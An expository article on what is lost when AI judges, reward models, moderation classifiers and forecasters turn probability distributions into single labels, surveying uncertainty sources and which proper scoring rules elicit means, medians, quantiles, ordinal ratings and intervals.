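# What is lost when uncertain AI judgments are reduced to single labels

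## What an AI judgment contains before it becomes a label

Developers use AI systems to make many judgments that people used to make, such as how good an answer is, whether a comment is abusive, or how likely an event is. Inside the system, the judgment is usually a set of probabilities over several possible answers. But engineers more often store a single label, like "toxic", "4 out of 5" or "the first answer is better", and people later act on that label. Quite different sets of probabilities can produce the same label, and a person who has only the label cannot tell them apart. How much that matters depends on what the label is for.

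### The systems that judge

An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares the outputs of AI systems, usually as a cheaper substitute for human raters. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) distinguishes judges that score one text at a time, judges that score two texts in the same prompt, and judges that only name the better of two. The developer chooses the scale. *UQLM* (2025), which presents a software package for measuring language models' uncertainty, offers four templates for the same judge: correct or incorrect, those two plus "uncertain", a five-point scale, or any value between 0 and 1.

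A reward model also scores responses, but its scores feed a training process. Developers fit it to human preferences and then use it to train another model. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a chance of winning. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$,

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

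where $r$ is the score. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to attach uncertainty to reward models, sets out the usual training procedure: over all pairs in the data, developers minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the response that the rater preferred. A narrow preference and an overwhelming one enter this sum in the same way, as one win.

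A classifier sorts inputs into categories. For example, the moderation service described in OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation returns a yes/no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 kinds of harmful content. The documentation gives the example of a frame from a war film, which scored 0.86 for violence, with the flag on, and 0.38 for graphic violence, with the flag off.

An AI forecaster is a language model, or a system built around one, that answers questions about the future by giving a probability, a number or a range.

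Where the truth eventually comes out, anyone can check stated probabilities against it. Calibration is the agreement between the two: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. The common measure is the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by their stated probability and computes

$$\text{ECE} \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{observed frequency in } B_m - \text{average stated probability in } B_m\,\big|.$$

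A forecaster can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster that gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but provides no information specific to tomorrow. This is one reason researchers also use scoring rules that reward telling wet days from dry ones.

### From probabilities to a decision

Suppose a developer asks an AI judge to rate a response from 1 to 5. A language model writes its text in small units called tokens, and before each one it computes a number, a logit, for every token it could write next. At the position where the rating belongs, five of those tokens are the digits 1 to 5. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), which proposes a method for bringing a judge's ratings closer to those of human raters, turns their logits $z_1, \dots, z_5$ into probabilities in the standard way:

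$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_5}}.$$

For a yes/no verdict, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and divides the sum by the combined probability of the "yes" and "no" tokens.

Some detail can be lost even before this point. Commercial services often return only the most probable tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, could use only the top five, though they found that the rest had almost no probability, often less than one part in a million. Written reasoning removes more. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how widely GPT-4o spread its probability across possible ratings on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. The standard deviation averaged about 10% of the length of the scale when the model gave its rating immediately, and about 4% when it wrote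 a short explanation first. They interpret this as a sign that the explanation has already committed the model to one line of argument. The probabilities at the rating position then describe the verdict given that argument, and leave out the other arguments the model might have written.

A read-out rule then turns the distribution into a reported answer by taking its most probable value (the mode), taking its average (the mean), or drawing a value at random. With a random draw, the answer depends partly on chance. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes a test with ten sampled ratings per response, in which one rating in five, and often more, differed from the most frequent one.

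The recorded result may contain less information than the judge reported. The documentation for Inspect, a tool for testing AI models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how this can happen. By default, according to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the judge must end with the grade C for correct or I for incorrect. If a panel of models does the grading, a grade needs more than half of the votes, so a 3–0 panel and a 2–1 panel produce the same result. The metadata keeps the individual votes, and a "collect" setting described in UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* keeps every grade as a list. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, the default is to convert both wrong and missing answers to 0.0 before computing any averages, so the averages cannot distinguish between them.

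In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) describe two typical uses of such records. A platform may block every text whose probability of being toxic reaches some cut-off, or a researcher may count the share of a model's outputs above the cut-off. They point out that where to put the cut-off is a policy decision. The creators of Civil Comments, a large dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings, chose 0.5. A platform can change the cut-off later only if it has stored the probabilities, because in a yes-or-no record 0.51 and 0.99 have both become "yes". In the war-film example, a children's website might want to block anything above 0.3 for graphic violence, and it would need the 0.38 to do so because the flag lets the frame through. Relying on scores also has a drawback, since OpenAI warns that policies built on them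 may need recalibration when it updates the model.

### Three formats for a report

A point report gives a single answer, which may be a class, a winner or a number. An ordinal report gives one position on an ordered scale, such as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, or "slightly better" on a scale from "much worse" to "much better". Unlike a set of unordered classes, an ordered scale shows that rating a 5 as a 4 is a smaller error than rating it as a 1, but not how much smaller. Anyone who averages ratings assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which a rating scale does not guarantee.

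A distributional report gives a probability for every possible answer. For a yes/no event, one number is enough, because a 70% chance of rain implies a 30% chance of no rain. A rating from 1 to 5 takes four numbers, because the five probabilities must add up to 100%. For a quantity such as next year's inflation rate, the distribution is a curve, and a forecast of "3%" gives only one point on it. A single number can therefore state a belief completely or leave most of it out, depending on the question. Both cases occur in a reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two scores give the full distribution over which response wins. But a score on its own doesn't show how well the training data constrained it, which is why the models that *RewardUQ* compares add an upper and a lower bound to each score.

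### Three responses on a five-point scale

Suppose an AI judge has rated three responses, with the following probabilities.

| Response | Judge's probabilities | Mode | Median | Mean | Chance of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% on 4, 45% on 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.45 | 0% |
| B | 55% on 4, 45% on 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.65 | 45% |
| D | 35% on 2, 65% on 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.65 | 0% |

A is good and possibly excellent, while B is either good or terrible. The mode is 4 for both, and the median (the score at which the running total of probability, counted from the lowest score, reaches one half) doesn't distinguish them either. The means differ clearly, at 4.45 for A and 2.65 for B.

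Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, prove the general point with a simple construction. Put probability $1-\varepsilon$ on one score $s$ and $\varepsilon$ on another score $t$, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. The mode is always $s$, while the mean, $(1-\varepsilon)s + \varepsilon t$, changes with $\varepsilon$. But they overstate the result when they describe the mean as preserving the full uncertainty of the judge's assessment. Response D has the same mean as B, 2.65, but D is reliably mediocre, with no chance of the lowest score. The mode does differ between B and D, but it ranks B, the riskier response, higher.

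The right summary depends on how it will be used. The mean is enough for ranking responses by average quality, if the steps of the scale are even. But a developer who wants to keep terrible answers away from users needs the last column, which neither the mode nor the mean contains.

### Where the spread comes from

The 55–45 split on response B could have different causes. Perhaps B is a joke that half the audience loves and the other half finds offensive. Perhaps the instructions don't specify whether an otherwise correct answer should get a low rating for the wrong tone, so 4 and 1 are both defensible. Or B may be a chemical calculation with a suspicious step that the judge cannot check, so one of the two ratings is wrong. The recorded label is 4 in all three cases, but each needs a different response. The sensible ones are deciding whose taste counts for the joke, rewriting the instructions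 on tone, and asking a chemist about the calculation.

Disagreement among raters is the easiest of these to observe, provided that several people rate each item. Chen and colleagues define the human distribution as the share of raters who chose each label, and the usual reference label as the most frequent choice. The reference label is therefore the same whether three of five raters chose it or all five did. But not all disagreement is worth preserving. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement with three kinds of error: the item may be hard, a rater may have lasting tendencies, and the same rater may slip when tired or distracted. A majority vote can reasonably correct slips. It works less well for lasting differences on a subject like hate speech, where they allow that each rater may have their own true label.

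Only some classifiers' scores refer to how people would judge a text. Perspective API's *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online* defines the score of Perspective, a toxicity classifier, as the likelihood that someone will perceive a text as toxic. OpenAI defines its classifier's score as the model's confidence that the content falls in a category. A 0.5 from Perspective can therefore be a well-informed estimate that readers would disagree, whereas a 0.5 from OpenAI's classifier means the model is unsure whether the content belongs in the category.

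When a question has more than one right answer, ratings can vary even if the raters don't disagree. Guerdan and colleagues contrast forced choice, in which a rater must pick one option, with response sets, in which the rater marks every reasonable option. Under forced choice, a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one, and the recorded answer then looks like a firm opinion.

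A similar situation arises when a language model is asked to "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", an example from *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026). A model that has learned both names may divide its probability between them, which looks like doubt from outside. *Why Don't You Know?* introduces 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. It uses them to test 16 methods that reduce a model's uncertainty to one confidence score, measuring across five models how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). Every method did worse when several answers were right, so a low score was a less reliable sign that the model was wrong. When the model was asked to state its own confidence, the result fell from 0.61 to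 0.26. For the method that did best on single-answer questions, it fell from 0.64 to 0.39.

That leaves the judge's own lack of knowledge. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates it from disagreement with a standard identity. Let $p$ be the true distribution of labels in the pool of raters, which nobody observes, and $m$ the best current estimate of it. Then

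$$H(m) = \mathbb{E}[H(p)] + I,$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of spread. The first term on the right is the disagreement one expects to find in the pool, and $I$ is the part due to ignorance of where the pool stands. Only the sum is visible in the distribution $m$. So even a full distributional report does not reveal the mixture, and an analyst needs something more, such as a count of the labels behind the estimate.

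Lail tested this on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases, which a language model had to judge from verbal descriptions. As Lail revealed more rolls, the estimate of inherent randomness stayed at 0.85 to 0.87 (the true value was 0.892), while the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052. The model's stated confidence was a poor measure of either. It averaged 91 out of 100 for dice whose descriptions contained no information, and 15 for dice whose descriptions made the bias nearly obvious.

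The distinction can also help developers choose which items need more labels. Lail tested this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each of several thousand sentence pairs by how the two sentences relate, by picking a tenth of the items for extra labels. Picking by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for picking by total spread. But picking the items with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3, so on this evidence a developer who keeps count of the labels gets most of the benefit without the model.

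Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or ignorance depends partly on what the analyst chooses to model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random in most analyses but predictable in one that includes the coin's exact physical state. Reward models involve the same choice. *RewardUQ* explains that the usual Bradley-Terry setup assigns all the randomness to the rater's choice and treats any uncertainty about the score as ignorance that more data could remove. Some researchers instead build random variation into the score itself, and under that approach some of the uncertainty would remain however many comparisons they collected.

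## Theory: which scoring rule suits each kind of report

Once developers know how a question turned out, they can score any of these reports, whether the uncertainty came from randomness, ignorance or both. A scoring rule turns a report and an outcome into a number, which developers use to compare forecasters and sometimes to train them. Some rules give forecasters the best score on average for reporting the probability they actually believe, but others reward exaggeration, which removes detail about their uncertainty before the report is reduced to a label.

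Statisticians developed the theory for people who hold beliefs and want a good score. It also applies to a language model if "belief" means the probabilities the model assigns, and "best report" means the output with the best expected score under those probabilities. Scores here are penalties, so lower is better, though some authors write them as rewards.

### Honest and dishonest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ and states the probability $q$. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the Brier score is $(q-y)^2$. Its expected value is

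$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = q^2 - 2pq + p$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster cannot affect the second term, and the first is zero only when $q = p$, so only the honest report gets the best expected score. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probabilities. The Brier score is also strictly proper, which means that every other report has a worse expected score.

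The leftover term, $p(1-p)$, is the score an honest forecaster should expect. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, so a forecaster can lower its average score by answering easier questions. Meteorologists correct for this with skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference forecast such as the historical average. But Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

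Now replace the square with the plain distance between $q$ and $y$. This linear score looks just as reasonable. With a belief of 0.6, its expected value is

$$0.6(1-q) + 0.4q = 0.6 - 0.2q,$$

which falls all the way to $q = 1$. The honest report of 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.48, and a report of 1 has 0.40. Under this rule any belief above one half becomes a 1 and any belief below one half becomes a 0. A developer who trained a model on it would be asking for probabilities and rewarding hard labels.

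Gneiting and Raftery show how badly the linear score can mislead with real weather forecasts. They used 16,015 records of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each with five runs of a weather model, and looked for the best factor by which to multiply the spread of the five runs. The spread was too narrow, since the typical error of the runs' average was 1.55 times as large. Four strictly proper scores were best at factors between 1.62 and 2.41, but the linear score was best at 0.05, which would have removed almost all the uncertainty from forecasts that were already overconfident.

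### How the strictly proper scores differ

There are infinitely many strictly proper scores. For a forecast with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_m$ over $m$ classes, when class $i$ turns out to be the right one, the three best known are

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} (\delta_{ij} - q_j)^2, \qquad \text{log} = -\ln q_i, \qquad \text{spherical} = 1 - \frac{q_i}{\sqrt{q_1^2 + \dots + q_m^2}},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. With two classes this Brier score is exactly twice $(q-y)^2$, which is worth checking before comparing published figures. The next table uses the single-number version.

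| Probability given to what happened | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

The Brier and spherical penalties level off near 1, so a forecaster that gave 1% to something that happened is penalized almost as much as one that gave 0.1%. The log penalty rises by 2.30 with each tenfold drop in that probability. It is infinite if the forecaster gave the event no chance, and one such mistake makes the forecaster's average penalty infinite too. Practitioners therefore often limit how extreme a probability can be. For example, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) kept all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the log penalty at about 6.9.

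The scores also penalize small errors differently. Suppose a forecaster states a probability $q$ that is four percentage points above the true probability $p$. The Brier score adds $(q-p)^2 = 0.0016$ to the expected penalty, whether the true probability is 50% or 1%. Under the log score, stating 5% instead of 1% adds nearly eight times as much as stating 54% instead of 50%. Under the spherical score, the error at 1% adds less than half as much as the error at 50%.

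An honest forecaster's expected penalty, plotted against $p$, forms an arch. For the Brier score, the arch is $p(1-p)$. If a forecaster always states the same $q$, the expected penalty is instead a straight line that touches the arch at $p = q$ and lies above it everywhere else. The gap between the line and the arch is the extra expected penalty for misreporting. It grows quickly where the arch bends sharply, and the log score's arch bends most sharply near 0 and 1. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some irregular cases, a score is proper exactly when it comes from an arch like this, and strictly proper when the arch has no straight stretches. McCarthy described the proper scores for a finite set of outcomes in 1956, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts how the theory developed during the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

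Ordinary accuracy is also a scoring rule. It gives a penalty of 0 if the most probable class was right and 1 otherwise, so for a yes/no event the arch has two straight sides that meet at a peak. Accuracy is therefore proper, because reporting honestly never raises the expected penalty, but it isn't strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% for the same event always get the same score.

Which strictly proper score to use depends on the decisions that people will base on the probabilities. Take a platform that blocks a comment when its probability of being toxic exceeds a cut-off $c$. That cut-off is right if blocking a harmless comment costs $c$ and letting a toxic one through costs $1-c$. Now suppose that the comment is toxic, that the stated probability is $q$, and that nobody knows yet which cut-off the platform will choose. Adding up the losses over all cut-offs with equal weight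 gives

$$\int_q^1 (1-c)\,dc = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2,$$

which is half the Brier score. If extreme cut-offs get more weight, in proportion to $1/(c(1-c))$, the same sum gives $-\ln q$, the log score. Gneiting and Raftery credit the general result to Schervish, who showed in 1989 that proper scores for yes/no events are weighted sums of this kind. The Brier score thus suits a developer with no idea where the cut-off will be. A developer who worries about rare disasters, and expects to act on probabilities of 1% or 2%, has a reason to prefer the log score, or a score from the beta family, in which the developer chooses the weights. Turtel and colleagues used two of these, one with its weight on low probabilities and one with its weight near 0.5, along with the three scores above, as training rewards, and the trained models differed even though all five scores have the same best report.

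### What a single answer reveals

A forecaster that can give only one answer has to summarize its distribution, and the penalty determines which summary is best. A penalty elicits a summary if reporting that summary gives a lower expected penalty than any other report.

Under 0–1 loss, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected penalty for answering $x$ is $1 - P(x)$, so the best answer is the mode. Under squared error, the expected penalty is $(x - \text{mean})^2$ plus the variance of the distribution, so the best answer is the mean. The proof for the Brier score was a special case of the squared-error result, because the mean of an outcome that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise is $p$.

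Absolute error elicits the median. If the forecaster raises its answer slightly, the answer moves closer to every outcome above it and away from every outcome below. This lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above. The linear score fails to elicit probabilities for the same reason. For a yes/no event it is absolute error, so a forecaster that believes the event has probability 0.6 does best by reporting the median, which is 1.

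Pinball loss tilts the balance. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$L_\alpha(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y-x) & \text{if the answer } x \text{ is too low,} \\ (1-\alpha)(x-y) & \text{if it is too high.} \end{cases}$$

The pinball loss elicits the $\alpha$-quantile, the value that the outcome falls at or below with probability $\alpha$. If the loss penalizes underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, the forecaster should report its 90% quantile.

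Response B from the earlier example had a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 1. A judge should report 4 if it is scored with 0–1 loss or absolute error, 2.65 if it is scored with squared error, and 1 if it is scored with pinball loss at the 10% level. With the same pinball loss, it should report 2 for mediocre response D and 4 for good response A. So if a developer wants to keep terrible answers away from users and can store only one number, a low quantile is a better choice than the mode, median or mean.

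A forecaster who isn't told which penalty applies can lose to a worse-informed one. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) illustrates this with a simulation of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knows the process and always forecasts the true mean, an "optimist" always says 5, and a "pessimist" always says 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician did best on squared error, with 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist did slightly better on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist did best on error relative to the forecast. Absolute error rewards forecasting the median, which was less than half the mean because the price distribution was skewed. When Gneiting let the statistician choose the best forecast for each penalty, the statistician won on absolute and relative error too. Gneiting advises either announcing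 the penalty in advance or asking for a specific summary, such as the mean, and scoring it with a penalty that fits. A prompt that asks a language model for its "best estimate" specifies neither a penalty nor a summary.

Even a well-matched penalty scores only the summary. Gneiting shows that applying such a penalty to the summary of a full distribution gives a proper scoring rule, but usually not a strictly proper one. For example, B and D have the same mean, so squared error on the mean gives a judge no reason to distinguish a gamble from a reliably mediocre result.

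### Summaries that no penalty elicits

No penalty can elicit a judge's uncertainty as a variance alone when each question has only one outcome, as *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) explains. If a penalty elicits a summary, then mixing two distributions that share a value of the summary must give a distribution with the same value. The variance does not meet this condition, because a forecaster who is sure of a 1 and a forecaster who is sure of a 5 both have a variance of zero, but an even mixture of their distributions has a variance of 4.

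One way around this is for the forecaster to report two means, one of the outcome and one of its square, from which anyone can compute the variance. Another is for the developer to collect more than one outcome per question. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) shows that two independent observations are enough to elicit whether a variance is high, medium or low, because half the squared difference between two independent ratings equals the variance on average. Developers with two raters per item can therefore test claims about disagreement that they could not test with one.

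On a five-point scale, 0–1 loss elicits the mode. For a continuous quantity such as next year's inflation rate, however, the chance of hitting any exact value is zero, so every answer has the same expected 0–1 loss. Gneiting left open whether another loss function could elicit the mode. Heinrich (2014), in *The mode functional is not elicitable*, proved that in general none can. The proof relies on distributions with a very tall, narrow peak, which can contain so little probability that a sample of any size may include no value near it.

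*Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) raises the objection that real forecasts rarely look like that, and proves that the result holds even for smooth distributions with a single peak. For example, one forecast of inflation might be nearly flat between 2% and 4% with a faint peak at 2.5%, and another might have its faint peak at 3.5%. If a penalty elicits the mode, the answer with the lower expected penalty must be 2.5% in the first case and 3.5% in the second, however faint the peaks. As the peaks fade, both distributions approach the same flat one, so the two answers must have equal expected penalties under it. Applying the same argument to every pair of answers and every interval around them eventually shows that the penalty must be the same for all answers, so it can't elicit the mode.

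A practical substitute is to give a penalty of 1 only when the answer misses by more than some tolerance, say half a percentage point. As Gneiting notes, the report that minimizes the expected penalty is then the midpoint of the one-point-wide interval with the most probability. This is a reasonable target, but it depends on the tolerance, which the developer has to state.

### Ordered scales

Suppose the true rating is 5. One forecast gives 50% to 5 and 50% to 4, and another gives 50% to 5 and 50% to 1. Most people would call the first forecast better, but both have a Brier score of 0.5 and a log score of 0.69, because neither score depends on which wrong rating received the other 50%.

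The ranked probability score does depend on it. It replaces the question "which rating?" with a series of yes/no questions: is the rating at most 1, at most 2, and so on. Let $F_k$ be the total probability that the forecast gives to ratings up to $k$. On a scale with $K$ steps,

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \big(F_k - \mathbf{1}\{y \le k\}\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le k\}$ is 1 if the true rating is at most $k$ and 0 otherwise. With a true rating of 5, all four of these indicators are 0. The forecast split between 5 and 4 has $F = (0, 0, 0, 0.5)$ and a score of 0.25. The forecast split between 5 and 1 has $F = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and a score of 1. Each term is a Brier score, so honesty minimizes every one of them, and the sum is strictly proper because the totals $F_k$ determine the whole distribution.

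Researchers disagree about whether near misses deserve credit. Gneiting and Raftery quote Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's final conclusions, and who showed that under some conditions this leaves only the log score and rescaled versions of it. Atmospheric scientists took the opposite view. If the true rating is 3, the log score ranks a forecast with 50% on 3 and 25% each on 1 and 5 above one with 45% on 3 and 27.5% each on 2 and 4, because the first gave the truth more probability. The ranked probability score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the first forecast and 0.15 for the second. It seems the better fit for ratings of quality, where a user would hardly notice the difference between a 3 and a 4 but would notice a 5 in place of a 1. It makes no sense for unordered classes, such as types of harmful content,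 because the result would depend on the arbitrary order in which they were listed.

A developer can also give some of the yes/no questions more weight than others. If avoiding 1s matters most, the question "is the rating at most 1?" can count ten times as much as the rest. The score stays strictly proper as long as every weight is positive.

When the judge reports only one position on the scale, absolute error elicits the median rating, which, unlike the mean, doesn't depend on the size of the steps. The penalties that Gneiting describes for eliciting a quantile include absolute error after any stretching of the scale that keeps the order. Suppose the developer decides that a 1 is bad enough to count as −5. Response B's mean drops from 2.65 to −0.05 and D's stays at 2.65, but their medians are still 4 and 3. The median is therefore the safer summary when nobody knows how far apart the steps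 are, though it still doesn't show B's 45% chance of a 1.

### When the report is a category

Ordinal reports often refer to the forecaster's own belief. A judge may have to answer "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain", as in one of the UQLM templates, or choose between "slightly better" and "much better". In *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions*, Lambert and Shoham (2009) worked out when a payment based on the chosen answer and the eventual outcome can make the truthful choice the best one.

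For a yes/no event, each answer must cover one unbroken range of probabilities. Suppose the penalty is 0 for a right verdict, 1 for a wrong one, and 0.3 for "uncertain". If a judge assigns probability $p$ to a response being correct, its expected penalty is $1-p$ for answering "correct" and $p$ for answering "incorrect". It should answer "correct" when $p$ is above 70%, "incorrect" when $p$ is below 30%, and "uncertain" in between. The developer can move these thresholds by changing the 0.3 penalty. If the prompt doesn't mention any penalties, "uncertain" has no fixed meaning, and two judges with the same probabilities can reasonably give different answers.

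If the two verdicts are merged, so that the judge can answer only "sure" or "unsure", no score that depends only on the answer and the outcome can elicit truthful answers. The expected score for each answer is linear in $p$, and two different straight lines cross at most once. Truthful answers would require "sure" to have the higher expected score at both ends of the range and the lower one in the middle, which takes two crossings. So a developer who wants to record confidence and check it later must record the verdict too.

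With three or more possible outcomes, the condition is stricter. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, use the example of sun, rain and snow. Every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty, and a set of answers divides the triangle into cells. A suitable payment exists exactly when the cells form a power diagram. This means that each answer $r$ has a site $s_r$ and a weight $w_r$, and that its cell consists of the beliefs $p$ for which

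$$\lVert p - s_r \rVert^2 - w_r^2$$

is smaller than for any other answer. "Which is most likely?" passes, with the sites at the corners and equal weights. But Borgwardt and Frongillo also draw a division with perfectly ordinary straight borders that fails. The reason is that the borders constrain one another. Each border consists of the beliefs at which two answers have equal expected payments, so the payments that fix the border between answers 1 and 2 and the border between 2 and 3 also fix the border between 1 and 3. The paper gives a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, that tests whether a proposed set of categories can work.

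### Quantities and ranges

The ranked probability score extends naturally to quantities. Instead of four yes/no questions there is one for every possible threshold, and an integral replaces the sum. If $F(z)$ is the probability the forecast gives to values up to $z$, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz = \mathbb{E}|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}|X-X'|,$$

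where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The second form is convenient for language models, since a developer can estimate it from repeated samples. The first term measures how far the forecast lies from the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, and without it the best forecast would be a single point at the median.

When the forecast is a single number $x$, $F$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $x$. The integrand is then 1 between $x$ and $y$ and 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS is the absolute error $|x-y|$. This lets a developer compare point forecasts and full distributions on one scale, in the units of the quantity being forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that next year's inflation rate follows a bell curve centred on 3%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Its expected CRPS is 0.56 points if it reports the curve and 0.80 points if it reports only "3%". *OPENESTIMATE*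 (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses the CRPS to score language models' estimates of salaries, company funding and health statistics.

The log score also works for quantities, using the height of the probability curve at the outcome instead of a probability, but a forecaster can exploit it. Gneiting and Raftery mention a 2005 forecasting competition in which the observed values came from a discrete set, so contestants could improve their log scores by putting tall, artificial spikes on those values. Forecasters could do the same with inflation figures, which statistical offices usually publish to one decimal place. The CRPS gives no comparable reward for a spike.

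Often a range is all that people want. A central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, and in general a $(1-\alpha)$ interval $[l,u]$ leaves out $\alpha/2$ on each side. The interval score is its width plus a charge for missing:

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\max(y-u,\,0).$$

For a 90% interval, each unit by which the outcome falls outside adds 20 to the score. If a forecaster gives 2% to 4% for inflation and it turns out to be 5%, the score is the interval's width of 2 plus a penalty of 20, or 22. An interval from 1% to 6% would have scored 5. The formula is the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, multiplied by $2/\alpha$, so it elicits the two quantiles.

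Developers who check that 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, and then choose the narrowest ones that do, can end up with worse intervals. Gneiting and Raftery tested three kinds of 95% interval on 100,000 simulated forecasts, and all three covered about 95% of the outcomes. The narrowest kind had an average width of 3.79, but it shrank to a single point in the periods when uncertainty was greatest. It still covered about 95% overall because it covered more than that at other times. The intervals taken from the true distribution were wider, averaging 4.00, but had a better interval score (9.55 against 10.64, where lower is better).

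### When the outcome is itself a soft label

All these rules compare a report with an outcome, but many AI judgments have no outcome to compare against. For example, no event settles whether a comment was toxic, so developers use human ratings instead. If 8 of 10 raters call a comment toxic, developers can use a soft label of 0.8 as the outcome.

The Brier score becomes $(q-a)^2$, where $a$ is the soft label, and the log score becomes

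$$-a \ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q),$$

which machine-learning engineers call cross-entropy. Both stay proper in the sense that matters here, because the best report is the expected value of $a$. They have different floors, however. With $a = 0.8$, a perfect report of 0.8 has a Brier score of 0 and a log score of 0.50. If the developer scores the same report against each rater's individual vote and averages the results, the log score is still 0.50, but the Brier score is 0.16. The gap, $a(1-a)$, doesn't depend on the report, so the ranking of two judges on the same comments doesn't change. But a Brier score against soft labels isn't comparable with one against individual votes.

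Scoring against a majority vote changes the judge's best report. Suppose that 60% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic, and that the judge knows this. If the recorded outcome is the majority vote of five random raters, that vote is "toxic" 68% of the time, so the best report under a strictly proper scoring rule is 68%. With 101 raters it is about 98%. The rule still elicits an honest probability, but of the event "most of the sampled raters object". A developer who reads the 98% as the share of people who object will be far off. Likewise, when another AI judge supplies the labels, the best report is a forecast of that judge's label.

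Soft labels can also hide a flaw in a scoring rule. If the soft label is the true share of raters, absolute error looks harmless, because reporting that share gives a perfect score. With few raters, absolute error can again favor a report that differs from the true share. When the true share is 60%, the best report under absolute error is 100% with one rater per comment and 67% with three. Under squared error, it is 60% for any number of raters.

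To separate disagreement among raters from the judge's uncertainty, as Lail does, the developer has to treat the share of raters who choose a given label as a quantity and ask the judge for a distribution over it. The CRPS would then reward a narrow curve around 0.5 if the judge is confident that the raters are evenly split, and two peaks, at 0 and 1, if it is confident that they all agree but can't predict which way.

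### Scores by format

| Format | What the forecaster reports | Suitable score | What the score elicits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | One class | 0–1 loss | Most probable class |
| Point | One number | Squared error | Mean |
| Point | One number | Absolute error | Median |
| Point | One number, at a stated level $\alpha$ | Pinball loss | $\alpha$-quantile |
| Ordinal | One position on a rating scale | Absolute error in steps | Median rating |
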